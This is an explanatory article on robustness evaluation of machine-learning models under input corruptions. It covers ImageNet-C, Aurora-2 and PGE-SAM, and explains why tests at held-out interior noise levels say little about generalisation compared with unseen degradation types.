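# Coverage and generalisation in robustness evaluations: what tests inside and outside the training range can show

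## Degradations, levels and training ranges

A robustness evaluation measures how much a machine-learning model's performance falls when its inputs are degraded. The evaluator runs the model on test items with known answers, such as labelled photographs, and records how many it gets right. The evaluator then degrades the same photographs in a controlled way, by adding noise or blur or by compressing them heavily, and runs the model again. The correct answers haven't changed, so any drop in the score is due to the degradation.

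Researchers test robustness because deployed systems regularly receive bad inputs. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, mention self-driving cars in hail, content filters faced with unusual compression artefacts and speech recognisers working over background music. In their measurements, ResNet-50, a mid-2010s image classifier long used as a standard for comparison, correctly classified 76.1% of clean photographs but only 39.2% of degraded ones. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) still cites as its motivation that models trained only on clean data can lose more than half their accuracy on degraded inputs.

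### Type, level and drop

A degradation, often called a "corruption" in the literature, is a change to the input that makes the task harder but leaves the correct answer the same. For example, adding noise to a photograph of a dog makes the dog harder to recognise, but the correct label is still "dog". In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) express this condition in terms of probability. The distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the relation between an input and its label, P(Y|X), does not.

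Degradations of this kind do not target any particular model, unlike adversarial examples, in which an attacker searches for a small change that fools one specific classifier. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines each kind of robustness with a formula. For a classifier f, an image x with label y and a set C of degradations c, robustness to degradation is the expected value of P(f(c(x)) = y) over C, whereas adversarial robustness is the minimum accuracy, under the worst small change an attacker can find. Because robustness to degradation is an average over C, it depends heavily on which degradations C contains.

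Evaluators identify a degradation by its type, such as Gaussian noise or motion blur, and its level, which is its strength on a stated scale. For Gaussian noise, the scale is usually σ, the standard deviation of the random number that the evaluator adds to each pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ = 0.10 changes a typical pixel by about a tenth of the full brightness range. The evaluator clips any values that fall outside that range. Motion blur needs a different scale, perhaps the length of the smear, and there is no natural way to convert between the two scales.

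Many benchmarks replace these physical scales with the numbers 1 to 5, which is convenient but can be slightly misleading. On the scale that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced, the five levels of Gaussian noise are σ = 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38, so each step multiplies the noise by roughly one and a half rather than adding a fixed amount. The same level can also reduce accuracy by different amounts for different types of degradation. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that the accuracy of CLIP, a widely used image-and-text model, drops visibly from level 3 upwards under Gaussian noise but only from level 4 under the closely related shot noise.

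The definition works less well at the highest levels, where the label stays correct but the picture may no longer contain enough evidence for anyone to find it. *SwordBench* leaves out level 5 because the object is often no longer visible. Li and colleagues checked their own degradations by training a large model directly on them. Accuracy on the hardest type rose from 24.6% to 67.4%, so missing information did not cause a good part of the original failure.

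The notation needed for all this is light. Write A(t, s) for a model's score on type t at level s, and A(clean) for its score on the undamaged items. The drop is then

A(clean) − A(t, s)

in percentage points, which is the plainest of several ways to compute it. For ResNet-50 above, with the degraded score averaged over many types and levels, the drop is 76.1 − 39.2 = 36.9 points.

### What the model has already seen

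A drop is hard to interpret without knowing what the model learned from. The training corpus consists of the data for the first, general round of training (pretraining), the data for any later specialised round (fine-tuning), and any artificially degraded copies that the developers made. Developers usually make such copies by data augmentation, in which software randomly alters training images but keeps their labels. Rusak and colleagues, for example, added Gaussian noise to half the images in every training batch and left the other half clean so that the model would not get worse at ordinary photographs.

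The training range for a type of degradation is the interval from the weakest to the strongest level in the training corpus. If developers train on Gaussian noise at the five σ values listed above, the range runs from 0.08 to 0.38. A test at σ = 0.15 uses a held-out interior level, meaning one that the developers left out of training but that lies between two levels they used. The range depends only on its two ends, so a corpus with noise at only 0.08 and 0.38 has the same range as one with all five levels.

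Each training range also applies to only one type of degradation. A model can have a wide training range for Gaussian noise but none for motion blur, if its training corpus contains no motion blur. A test may therefore use a level inside the training range, a level outside it, or a type of degradation absent from training, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

### ImageNet-C

Most later work copied its format from ImageNet-C, the benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich built on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. They fixed the set of degradations so that researchers could not change the criteria or report only favourable cases. The set has 15 types in four families, each type at five levels, which makes 75 combinations. They also supplied one extra type per family for use during development.

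| Family | The 15 tested types | Spare type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | speckle noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog | spatter |
| Digital | brightness, contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression | saturation |

Every type imitates something that happens to real pictures. Shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and zoom blur appears when a camera moves quickly towards an object. Software applies all of them to ImageNet's validation images, which are separate from its training images. Where possible, it also varies the effect within a level so that, for example, no two images get the same fog.

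A level number does not fully specify a degradation. The published files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that these files are significantly harder than the same degradations applied in memory. Two laboratories could therefore test the same model at the same t and s and get different values of A(t, s) if one used the published files and the other applied the degradations in memory.

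The format spread quickly. Hendrycks and Dietterich also released versions for smaller images, and within about a year other groups had made Pascal-C, Coco-C and Cityscapes-C for tasks beyond classification and MNIST-C for handwritten digits. The survey *Larger is not Better* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) lists further datasets based on it, including one that uses the three-dimensional geometry of the scene to make its fog and blur more realistic. In 2025, Li and colleagues designed six new types of degradation and still gave each five levels.

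### The rule against training on the test types

In the first version of the ImageNet-C paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) say that networks should not train on any of the benchmark's 75 combinations of corruption type and severity. They wanted to measure robustness to novel degradations, and they compared networks with people, who can cope with a new Instagram filter without practising on it first. The version published a year later is less strict. It discourages training on the tested types, asks researchers who do it to report it, and allows training on other distortions such as uniform noise. An appendix warns that researchers who fit the tested types directly will overestimate their model's robustness.

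The rule is easy to follow when everyone trains on clean photographs. It is much harder to follow when researchers try to improve performance on noisy images, because the obvious method is to train on noisy images. Variations of this method have become standard, and *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes data augmentation as a dominant direction in the field. Every such method adds altered images to the training data, so researchers have to decide which alterations are too close to those in the test.

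Uniform noise, which is permitted, shows the difficulty. Gaussian and uniform noise both add an independent random number to every pixel and differ only in the shape of the distribution. Rusak and colleagues measured how much noise it takes to make ResNet-50 misclassify the median test image. Before any noise training, it took 39.0 for Gaussian noise and 39.1 for uniform noise. After training on Gaussian noise alone, it took 74.8 and 74.9. For this network, at least, training on Gaussian noise helped as much against uniform noise as against Gaussian noise, although only Gaussian noise was a test type.

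*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019), an augmentation method that mixes several altered copies of an image, follows the strict reading of the rule. It excludes every operation that overlaps with ImageNet-C, including changes of contrast, colour and brightness, and uses no noise or blur. When the paper compares AugMix with a method that pastes patches of Gaussian noise into images, it replaces the Gaussian noise with uniform noise to comply with the rule.

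Rusak and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately trained on Gaussian noise, in one case at exactly the five σ values used in the test. They put the affected scores in brackets and reported a second set that excluded the three noise types. Accuracy rose from 39.2% to 49.2% over all 15 types, but only from 42.3% to 45.2% over the 12 types that are not noise. These averages imply that accuracy on the three noise types rose from about 27% to 65%, so most of the ten-point gain came from the family used in training. Training with a single, better-chosen σ of 0.5 raised accuracy on the other 12 types to 47.1%, which is a real improvement outside the noise family. They left the brackets off for another model, trained on noise that a second network had learned to generate, arguing that this noise was different enough from the test. A reader may well agree, but this is a judgement call, which the original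 rule did not require.

Excluding the tested degradation types from training by name may not ensure that they fall outside the training range either. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, point out that overlaid, shifted copies of an image look much like a blur, and that models trained on such overlays get better at handling motion blur even though nothing in their training is labelled as motion blur.

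*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up public leaderboards, including one that ranks models by their accuracy on common image degradations, averaged over types and levels. Its restrictions on entrants concern zero gradients, randomness and optimisation loops, which can make an adversarial attack fail without making the model any better. The restrictions do not bar models that trained on the tested degradations.

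The rule against training on the test degradations is almost impossible to follow for models that learn from images scraped from the web. Li and colleagues searched LAION, a web-scale dataset, and easily found images with degradations like those in ImageNet-C, such as blur and compression artefacts. They also found that ImageNet-C scores have started to level off, and they argue that these scores can't show whether models generalise better or were just trained on the test degradations.

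Wang and colleagues still state the rule as a condition of unbiased evaluation, and recent work often serves the same purpose with a different setup. In *BIRD* (2025), a method for passing robustness from one model to another, the teacher models train on the 15 test types and the student models are tested on the four spare ones. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) reports results on the usual ImageNet-C types and on a second set that Mintun and colleagues chose to differ from them.

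### An invented classifier

The following model and its scores are invented. A team trains an image classifier on clean photographs and on copies with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. The training data contains no blur. The training range for Gaussian noise is 0.05 to 0.20, and σ = 0.15 is a held-out level inside that range. The team then tests the classifier on six versions of the same test photographs, with motion blur at one fixed level.

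| Test images | In the training corpus? | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | yes | 90% | – |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.10 | yes | 86% | 4 points |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.15 | no | 84% | 6 points |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.20 | yes | 81% | 9 points |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.30 | no | 62% | 28 points |
| Motion blur | no | 55% | 35 points |

The team could accurately write that its classifier is robust to held-out noise, because the classifier loses only 6 points at σ = 0.15, a level the team never used in training. The team could also accurately write that the same classifier loses 35 points on blur (90 − 55 = 35).

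## What coverage and generalisation mean

The invented classifier's training had prepared it for the held-out noise level but not for motion blur. Coverage is the extent to which the training corpus contains the tested degradations or close equivalents. Generalisation to unseen degradation is good performance on degradations that the corpus does not cover. To measure generalisation, an evaluator needs to test degradations outside the coverage. A level that the developers skipped may still be covered, because the corpus may contain close equivalents.

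The in-corpus drop is the drop on covered degradations, including held-out interior levels. The out-of-corpus drop is the drop on degradations that training did not cover, because their level is beyond the training range or their type is absent from training. For the invented classifier, the tests at σ = 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 give in-corpus drops, while the tests at σ = 0.30 and on motion blur give out-of-corpus drops.

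### Six positions for a test

A test can be in any of the positions below relative to the training corpus. Most of the examples use the invented classifier, which was trained on Gaussian noise at σ = 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20.

| Position | Example | Strongest claim that a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Trained level, new items | σ = 0.10 on new photographs | The model handles this type at this level on items it has not met |
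| Held-out interior level | σ = 0.15 | Performance does not collapse between these two trained levels |
| Level beyond the range | σ = 0.30 | Robustness to this type extends at least as far as this level |
| New combination of trained types | Noise plus compression, after training on each separately | The model handles these types together, at these levels |
| Unseen type resembling a trained one | Uniform noise | The benefit of training extends to a close relative |
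| Unseen type unlike any trained one | Motion blur | The model generalises to this particular unseen type |

Even the top row is worth testing, because a model could memorise its noisy training photographs and fail on new ones. In the bottom row, a good score on motion blur supports a claim only about motion blur, and a claim about unseen degradations in general requires testing several unrelated types.

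Two of the positions do not clearly belong under either drop. Rusak and colleagues found that Gaussian training helped almost equally against Gaussian and uniform noise, so for their network uniform noise counts as a close equivalent despite its different name, and belongs with the in-corpus results. The parts of a new combination are covered, but the corpus may contain nothing like the whole, so it is safest to report it separately.

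### Seen, unseen, matched and mismatched

"In-corpus" and "out-of-corpus" are not standard terms. Papers more often call test conditions "seen" or "unseen", and speech researchers also use "matched" and "mismatched". In-corpus roughly corresponds to seen and matched, and out-of-corpus to unseen and mismatched.

The biggest difference is at interior levels. Someone who compares levels with the exact training settings will call σ = 0.15 unseen, although its drop is in-corpus. "Matched" usually describes how closely a whole test set resembles the training data, so a matched set may contain levels beyond the training range. "Unseen" needs a noun after it, since a paper may mean unseen photographs, datasets or degradations.

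### Three meanings of "inside"

"Inside the training data" is ambiguous too. It can refer to the interval of levels, mixtures of the training distributions, or the support of the training data.

The interval of levels is simply the training range, which contains σ = 0.15.

A mixture is a population of test items drawn from the training distributions, with the distribution chosen at random for each item. In an equal mixture of two noise levels, half the photographs have mild noise (σ = 0.10) and half have heavy noise (σ = 0.20). The average level is 0.15, but no photograph has noise at that level.

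The individual noise values do not match either. Before clipping, noise at σ = 0.15 changes a pixel by more than 0.6 about 6 times in 100,000. The equal mixture does so about 135 times in 100,000, because 0.6 is only three standard deviations when σ = 0.20. No other weights would match, because any weight on σ = 0.20 produces too many very large values, and zero weight leaves only noise at σ = 0.10. So noise at σ = 0.15 is inside the interval but is not a mixture of noise at 0.10 and 0.20.

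The support of the training data is the set of inputs that the training process could have produced. This definition is far too broad for measuring coverage. Gaussian noise can take any value, however improbable, so if pixel values are not clipped, adding even one level of it to the training images puts every possible image in the support, including motion-blurred ones. It is more useful to check whether the training data contains many examples close to the test input, but this requires deciding what "many" and "close" mean.

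### The guarantee for mixtures

Mixtures come with an exact guarantee. Let L₁, L₂ and so on be a model's expected losses on new items from each training distribution. With a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expected loss is the error rate. A mixture draws from distribution e with probability λₑ, where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The expected loss on the mixture is then the weighted average of the separate losses:

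L(mixture) = λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + … ≤ max(L₁, L₂, …)

The inequality holds because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged. The invented classifier has error rates of 14% at σ = 0.10 and 19% at σ = 0.20, so its error on any mixture of the two lies between 14% and 19%, and on an equal mixture it is 16.5%. The inequality holds for every model, whatever its error at other values of σ, as long as the score is an average over items.

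Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, study the problem of training on several distributions, which they call environments, and then doing well on a related new one. They define interpolation in terms of mixtures of the training environments. If an adversary inspects the trained model and picks the mixture on which the model does worst, the adversary can always pick one of the original environments, so a worst-case test over all mixtures is no harder than testing the environments one by one.

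A benchmark average is also a score on a mixture. ResNet-50's 39.2% on ImageNet-C is the equally weighted average of its scores on 75 combinations of corruption type and severity level, so it must have scored 39.2% or less on at least one of them.

### Why an interior level needs another assumption

None of this applies to σ = 0.15, because it is not a mixture. Rosenfeld and colleagues mention in a footnote that if we had a model of how the data arises, it would be natural to interpolate its parameters instead. The noise level σ is such a parameter, but they do not analyse this kind of interpolation.

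The invented classifier scored 84% at σ = 0.15, but the mixture argument doesn't rule out a score of 40%. To rule that out, an evaluator has to assume that accuracy changes smoothly with σ. Accuracy was 86% at σ = 0.10, so if it never changes by more than K points for each 0.01 of σ, it must be at least 86 − 5K at σ = 0.15. That minimum is 81% if K is 1, but only 61% if K is 5.

A tiny change in the noise level σ barely changes the distribution of noisy images, so it can barely change a classifier's accuracy, but this guarantee is too weak to be of much practical use. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, enough for anyone with the clean original to measure the noise level to within about 0.0003. In principle, a classifier could therefore work well at 0.10 and 0.20 and fail at 0.15. The accuracy of trained networks usually varies more smoothly than that, but evaluators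 have to check this by testing.

Another possible assumption is that more degradation never helps, which would put the score at 0.15 between 81% and 86%. This assumption doesn't always hold. Nguyen, Mai and Le (2026) report in *PGE-SAM* that one version of SAM-Med2D, a program that outlines objects in medical images, scored 60.5 on clean images, 61.6 on lightly degraded ones, 63.4 at the medium level and 62.2 at the heavy level.

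### Extrapolation with negative weights

Rosenfeld and colleagues also examine a definition of extrapolation that extends mixtures. The weights still add up to 1, but each may fall as low as −α, where α is a fixed limit. With α = 0.5, one allowed combination is 1.5 times the σ = 0.10 distribution minus half the σ = 0.20 distribution. This combination assigns negative probability to large noise values, so it does not describe any set of images. They therefore apply the weights to the losses.

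This differs from testing at a higher noise level. With α = 0.5, the invented classifier's worst extrapolated error is 1.5 × 19 − 0.5 × 14 = 21.5%, but its actual error at σ = 0.30 is 38%.

The paper uses a repeated game to compare the difficulty of interpolation and extrapolation. In each round, a player chooses a model, an opponent chooses a combination of environments, and the player incurs the model's expected loss on that combination. The player's regret after T rounds is their total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. A good learner's regret should grow more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

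If the opponent can only use mixtures, the best achievable regret grows like log T. The player achieves it through ordinary training, choosing each time the model with the lowest total loss on everything met so far. If the opponent can use negative weights and react to the player's choices, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret shrinks to zero. Even when the opponent has to fix every move in advance, making average regret shrink to zero is NP-hard, which means no fast algorithm is known and most computer scientists believe none exists.

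The reason is that subtracting one loss from another can leave a surface with many separate valleys, even though the paper assumes that each loss is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point. Adding such losses just gives another bowl. The proof uses this difference to encode a known hard problem, finding the largest set of unconnected points in a network, in the subtraction of one bowl from another.

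The gap is mainly computational. With negative weights, regret grows at least as fast as √T, and a noisy version of ordinary training can achieve that rate if it can solve the hard optimisation problem. Going from 100 rounds to 10,000 doubles log T and multiplies √T by ten, so the difference is real but not exponential.

This result does not prove that σ = 0.30 is exponentially harder than σ = 0.15. Neither level is a combination of the kind the theorems cover, and the losses of deep networks are not bowl-shaped.

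### Aurora-2, cell by cell

Aurora-2 is a speech benchmark in which a system recognises spoken strings of English digits with artificially added noise. The noise level is given as the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels, where lower numbers mean more noise. At 20 dB the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, at 0 dB they are equal, and at −5 dB the noise has about three times the power of the speech. A typical procedure, used for UT Dallas' *NOIZEUS*, a speech corpus that reuses Aurora's noise recordings, is to cut a random stretch of noise as long as the utterance, scale it to the chosen SNR and add it to the speech.

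In the original design, which Hirsch and Pearce published in 2000, the noisy training set contains four noises at 20, 15, 10 and 5 dB, along with clean speech. The tests add four more noises and go down to −5 dB.

| Test set | Noise | 20, 15, 10 and 5 dB | 0 and −5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Subway, babble, car, exhibition hall | Trained level, new items | Level beyond the range |
| B | Restaurant, street, airport, train station | Unseen type resembling a trained one | The same, with more noise than any training item |
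| C | Subway, through a different filter | Trained noise plus an unseen filter | The same, with noise beyond the range |
| C | Street, through a different filter | Unseen noise plus an unseen filter | The same, with more noise than any training item |

Each set also includes speech without added noise. In sets A and B this is the clean condition, but in set C the speech is still filtered, which is a degradation not seen in training. None of the cells is a held-out level between the trained ones, such as 12 dB, or a new combination of only trained types.

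Set B's place in the table depends on how closely its noises resemble those in training. Droppo and Acero (2005), in *Maximum Mutual Information SPLICE Transform for Seen and Unseen Conditions*, describe its noise conditions as mismatched, but they also note that the noises have similar long-term spectra to those in training. This means the energy is spread over low and high frequencies in much the same way, although the recordings come from different places. Their baseline recogniser got 7.16% of words wrong on set A and 7.38% on set B. The small gap is evidence about how the recogniser handles similar background noises, but it tells us little about how it would handle, say, a dropped connection.

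Droppo and Acero then trained SPLICE, a step that adjusts the sound features before recognition, to reduce errors on the training noises. The largest version lowered the error rate on set A to 6.37% after three rounds of training. On set B, its best result was 7.21% after one round, but it had lost that gain by the fourth. Droppo and Acero point out that because the benchmark's overall score averages the three sets, an improvement on familiar noises could outweigh a loss on unfamiliar ones.

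These positions also depend on which training set the developers use. NII's *IPSJ SIG-SLP Speech Recognition Evaluation Environment* describes a Japanese version of Aurora-2 with both a clean and a noisy training set. If a recogniser trains only on the clean set, every noise in set A becomes an unseen type, although the test files are the same. In *Evaluation of SPLICE*, Droppo, Deng and Acero (2002) followed the benchmark's own training and testing procedure so that any gain would come from their method. This also keeps each cell in the same position from one paper to the next. The version still matters, because the revised release changed the babble noise, according to ISLRN's *AURORA Project Database 2.0*.

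### PGE-SAM and its new datasets

Nguyen and colleagues use "extrapolation" in another way. Their system, PGE-SAM, builds on the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines an object after a user clicks on it or draws a box around it. PGE-SAM adds a component that uses the location of the user's clicks to repair the model's internal representation of a degraded image. The main score is the area shared by the predicted and correct outlines, divided by the total area they cover together, on a scale from 0 to 100.

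The team trained the medical version on 12 datasets and held out five others. In the supplement, they describe tests on the training datasets' validation images as interpolation and tests on the held-out datasets as "extrapolation performance beyond the training distribution". The held-out datasets do contain new kinds of images. For example, they include colonoscopy pictures, which are in none of the training datasets.

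The degradations, however, all come from the same eight general types, such as noise, blur and JPEG compression, and the software picks two to four types for each image. The paper gives one set of level ranges for all datasets. The noise setting runs from 0.05 to 0.15 for light degradation, 0.15 to 0.30 for medium and 0.30 to 0.50 for heavy, which leaves no gap for a held-out interior level.

A fourth setting adds artefacts specific to the kind of scan. Each artefact type listed for the new datasets also appears in training. The new brain scans get the same three as the training brain scans, and the new lung scans get the same two as the abdominal CT scans. The colonoscopy images get reflections, dark corners and shadows, which all occur in training, but no training dataset lists all three, so the combination may be new. The software may also draw a reflection differently for colonoscopy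 than for ultrasound, so matching names don't quite prove coverage. Still, this setting mostly tests new images with covered degradations.

PGE-SAM's score fell by 3.6 points from clean images to the heaviest setting on its training datasets (85.8 to 82.2) and by 6.8 points on the new ones (78.4 to 71.6). Ordinary SAM, which did not train on any of these medical datasets, lost 6.9 points on PGE-SAM's training datasets and 17.0 on the new ones, so the degradations seem to do more damage to the new datasets whatever a model has learned. PGE-SAM's larger drop there may therefore not be due to unfamiliar images. It lost less than half as many points as SAM on the new datasets, which is good evidence that its handling of covered degradations carries over to new kinds of image.

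The paper also tests new degradations, using a separate version of PGE-SAM for everyday photographs. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on a pipeline of 15 degradation types from an earlier system, RobustSAM, without training it on that pipeline. Two of the four test datasets had also supplied training images, so the results cover both familiar and new images under both familiar and new pipelines. The table gives the drop from the clean score in points, with SAM first and PGE-SAM second.

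| Dataset | In PGE-SAM's training? | Training pipeline, heaviest level | New pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinObject-5K | yes | 18.3 → 8.1 | 5.8 → 2.3 |
| LVIS | yes | 14.3 → 7.3 | 4.4 → 2.4 |
| ECSSD | no | 21.8 → 14.2 | 4.7 → 3.7 |
| COCO | no | 13.6 → 7.5 | 3.4 → 2.1 |

PGE-SAM loses less on the new pipeline than on the one it trained on. So does SAM, which trained on neither, so the new pipeline is milder than the heaviest training level. A small drop on an unseen degradation may just mean that the degradation was weak. The share of SAM's loss that PGE-SAM avoids is more informative. On the new pipeline, this share is 60% and 44% for the two familiar datasets, but 21% and 37% for the two new ones. Four datasets are too few to establish a pattern, but finding one requires testing on both familiar and new images.

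A new pipeline can still produce familiar types of degradation. PGE-SAM trained on random combinations of common degradations, and the 15 types include blur and noise as well as low light and bad weather. Some of the 15 are probably close to its training data, and the average over all of them does not separate these from the rest.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the models on real photographs, where PGE-SAM beat SAM by 2.4 points in low light, 0.9 in bad weather and 1.9 under water. These photographs have no clean versions, so nobody can calculate how much the conditions lowered each model's score. PGE-SAM also beats SAM by between 0.6 and 5.3 points on the clean versions of the four datasets above, so its whole gain on the real photographs could come from better outlining in general.

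## Why a held-out level inside the range is weak evidence

The invented classifier scored 84% at σ = 0.15, a held-out noise level between two that it had trained on. Its team might take this as a sign that the classifier copes with unfamiliar inputs in general. The argument against that reading has four steps:

1. Scores usually fall steadily as the level of a degradation rises.
2. The score at an interior level therefore lies between the scores at the trained levels on either side.
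3. A model that can handle only this type of degradation will pass the interior test, and so will a model with a general remedy for bad inputs.
4. A pass therefore tells the evaluator very little about which of these models they have.

Everything rests on the claim that scores fall steadily, which is empirical and sometimes false.

### How much the test can reveal

The classifier scored 86% at σ = 0.10 and 81% at σ = 0.20, both on new photographs. If more noise never helps, then

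A(noise, 0.10) ≥ A(noise, 0.15) ≥ A(noise, 0.20)

and the score at 0.15 must lie between 81% and 86%. The team could have worked this out before running the test, which could only reveal where in those five points the score fell. The motion-blur test could have given almost anything from chance level to about 90%, and nothing in the noise results pointed to 55%.

The margin of error in an ordinary test is also nearly as wide as the five-point bracket. With 1,000 photographs, a score of 84% has a margin of about 2.3 points either way. Testing every level on the same photographs reduces the error in the comparison, but the result can still narrow the team's estimate by five points at most.

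Even a weak model's accuracy at a held-out noise level should fall between its accuracies at the trained levels on either side. For example, a classifier that scores 50% at σ = 0.10 and 30% at σ = 0.20 should score between 30% and 50% at σ = 0.15. An evaluator can therefore judge how well a model handles noise inside its range mostly from its scores at the trained levels.

### Two models that both pass

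Two classifiers can score the same on Gaussian noise for different reasons. One has learned only to ignore Gaussian noise. The other recognises objects by features that survive most kinds of damage, such as their overall shape. Both do well at noise levels 0.10 and 0.20, so both should do well at the held-out level of 0.15. They differ on motion blur, where the first classifier's training doesn't help.

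Bayes' rule shows how far each test should move an evaluator who doesn't know which classifier they have. Suppose they start with a 25% chance that it is the generalist. Suppose also that a generalist passes the interior test with probability 0.97 and a specialist with probability 0.95. After a pass, the chance that the classifier is a generalist is

(0.25 × 0.97) / (0.25 × 0.97 + 0.75 × 0.95) = 0.2425 / 0.955 ≈ 25.4%

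Suppose the probabilities for an unseen type are 0.70 and 0.10. The same calculation gives 0.175 / 0.25 = 70%. All these inputs are illustrative.

| Result | Probability if generalist | Probability if specialist | Chance of generalist afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at an interior level | 0.97 | 0.95 | 25.4% |
| Fail at an interior level | 0.03 | 0.05 | 16.7% |
| Pass on an unseen type | 0.70 | 0.10 | 70% |
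| Fail on an unseen type | 0.30 | 0.90 | 10% |

The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. The strength of the evidence from a pass depends on the ratio of a generalist's pass probability to a specialist's, which is 1.02 for the interior test and 7 for the unseen type. Since a generalist can't pass more than 100% of the time, an interior test could reach a ratio of 7 only if specialists passed it less than about 15% of the time. Even if specialists passed it 80% of the time, an interior pass would raise the probability that the model is a generalist from 25% to only 29%.

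The 0.10 depends on the unseen type being unlike the trained one. If the team tested on uniform noise instead, a specialist in Gaussian noise would probably pass, as Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50 did, and the result would be about as uninformative as the one at σ = 0.15.

More interior tests don't help much either. If the results were independent, passes at ten interior levels would raise the chance of a generalist from 25% to 29%. They are not independent, because the same two trained levels bracket several of the tested levels. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026), which relates classification errors to changes inside the model as it processes degraded images, treats the five levels of each ImageNet-C corruption type as related for this reason, and resamples whole types to estimate uncertainty. After removing the effect of level, it finds a correlation of 0.53, with a 95% interval from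 0.19 to 0.77. The interval is wide for 75 conditions because they come from only 15 types.

### Is a new noise level new data?

One could object that σ = 0.15 really is unfamiliar, because images have so many dimensions. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the length of the noise (the square root of the sum of its squared values) is almost exactly σ × √150,528, or about 388σ. That is about 38.8 at σ = 0.10 and 58.2 at σ = 0.15, and each length varies by only about 0.1 between draws.

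Before clipping, the noisy copies of a photograph therefore lie on thin shells around it. The training copies are on shells with radii of about 19.4, 38.8 and 77.6, and the test copies are on a separate shell at 58.2. On this view, the training data contains nothing like the test images, and a good score on them is real generalisation.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) seems to support this. It counts a new item as interpolation only if the item lies in the convex hull of the training items, meaning that some weighted average of them reproduces it exactly. When there are many dimensions, this almost never happens. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, the number of training points needed is roughly 2^(d/2)/d, or about 11 trillion when d is 100, according to a theorem the paper cites.

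They found the same in real data. Using an ImageNet-trained network that describes each image with 512 internal values, they checked how many test images fell inside the hull of about a million training images. The share was 90% with 10 of the 512 values, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. They conclude that current models are practically always extrapolating.

Other papers make similar observations. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes that most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape is near its boundary, so even ordinary test data requires extrapolation in this sense. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, lie outside the convex hull of the training set, both as pixels and in a late layer of a trained network. *Over-parameterization* (2022) finds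 significant extrapolation even when each image is represented by 64 internal values.

The interior test is still weak evidence despite these results. The images that fell outside the hull were ordinary clean test images, which the models handle well. If clean photographs, σ = 0.15 and motion blur all count as extrapolation, then we can't use that label to predict which of them will be difficult. Balestriero and colleagues similarly argue that the hull is a poor guide to performance and call for better definitions.

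The distance between noise shells also doesn't show that a held-out level is hard, because distance in pixel space is a poor measure of how hard an image is to classify. Two independent draws of noise at σ = 0.10 are about 54.9 apart, which is more than the length of either. A fresh noisy copy at a trained level is therefore also far from every copy the model trained on, yet it is no surprise when the classifier gets it right.

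In a direct reply, *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) gives an example that fits noise levels well. Two artificial neurons respond to a single quantity, each most strongly at its own preferred value. Two training points mark the ends of an interval, and the test points lie between them. If we plot one neuron's activity against the other's, the test points follow a curve, while the convex hull of the training points is the straight line between the curve's ends. Every test point is therefore outside the hull, even though it lies between the training points on the original scale.

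He then tested small networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. He could compress the 128 values in the layer before the final decision to eight, and sometimes four, without losing accuracy, and most test images were then inside the training hull. With 16 values only about half were inside, so he could compare images inside and outside the hull. Distance to the nearest training image predicted correct answers better than whether an image was inside the hull, except in one weak set of CIFAR-10 models for some distance measures. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes that both sides are probably right, because most predictions are extrapolation in terms of the hull but close to interpolation in terms of the smaller set of variables that underlies the data.

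The bracket concerns the average score as a function of one such variable, σ. On that scale, 0.15 is between 0.10 and 0.20 however far apart the images are. In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, Ord (2024) separates points between the data from points further along the same line, and uses "hyperpolation" for points off the line. If we plot degradation settings with noise on one axis and blur on another, the invented classifier trained only along the noise axis, so testing it at σ = 0.15 is interpolation, testing it at σ = 0.30 is extrapolation, and testing it on motion blur is hyperpolation.

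This answer depends on three assumptions. The score must be an average over many images, so that oddities of single images cancel out. It must fall as σ rises for this particular model after training. The model must also not have learned each trained level as a separate case, which the separate shells would allow. Unlike the guarantee for mixtures, the bracket is supported only by experience that these assumptions usually hold.

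### Do scores fall steadily?

The effects of most types of degradation seem to grow with the level. In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) measured how a program that finds people in photographs behaved under 17 types of degradation, each at five levels. For 15 of the types, its behaviour moved further from its behaviour on clean images at each higher level.

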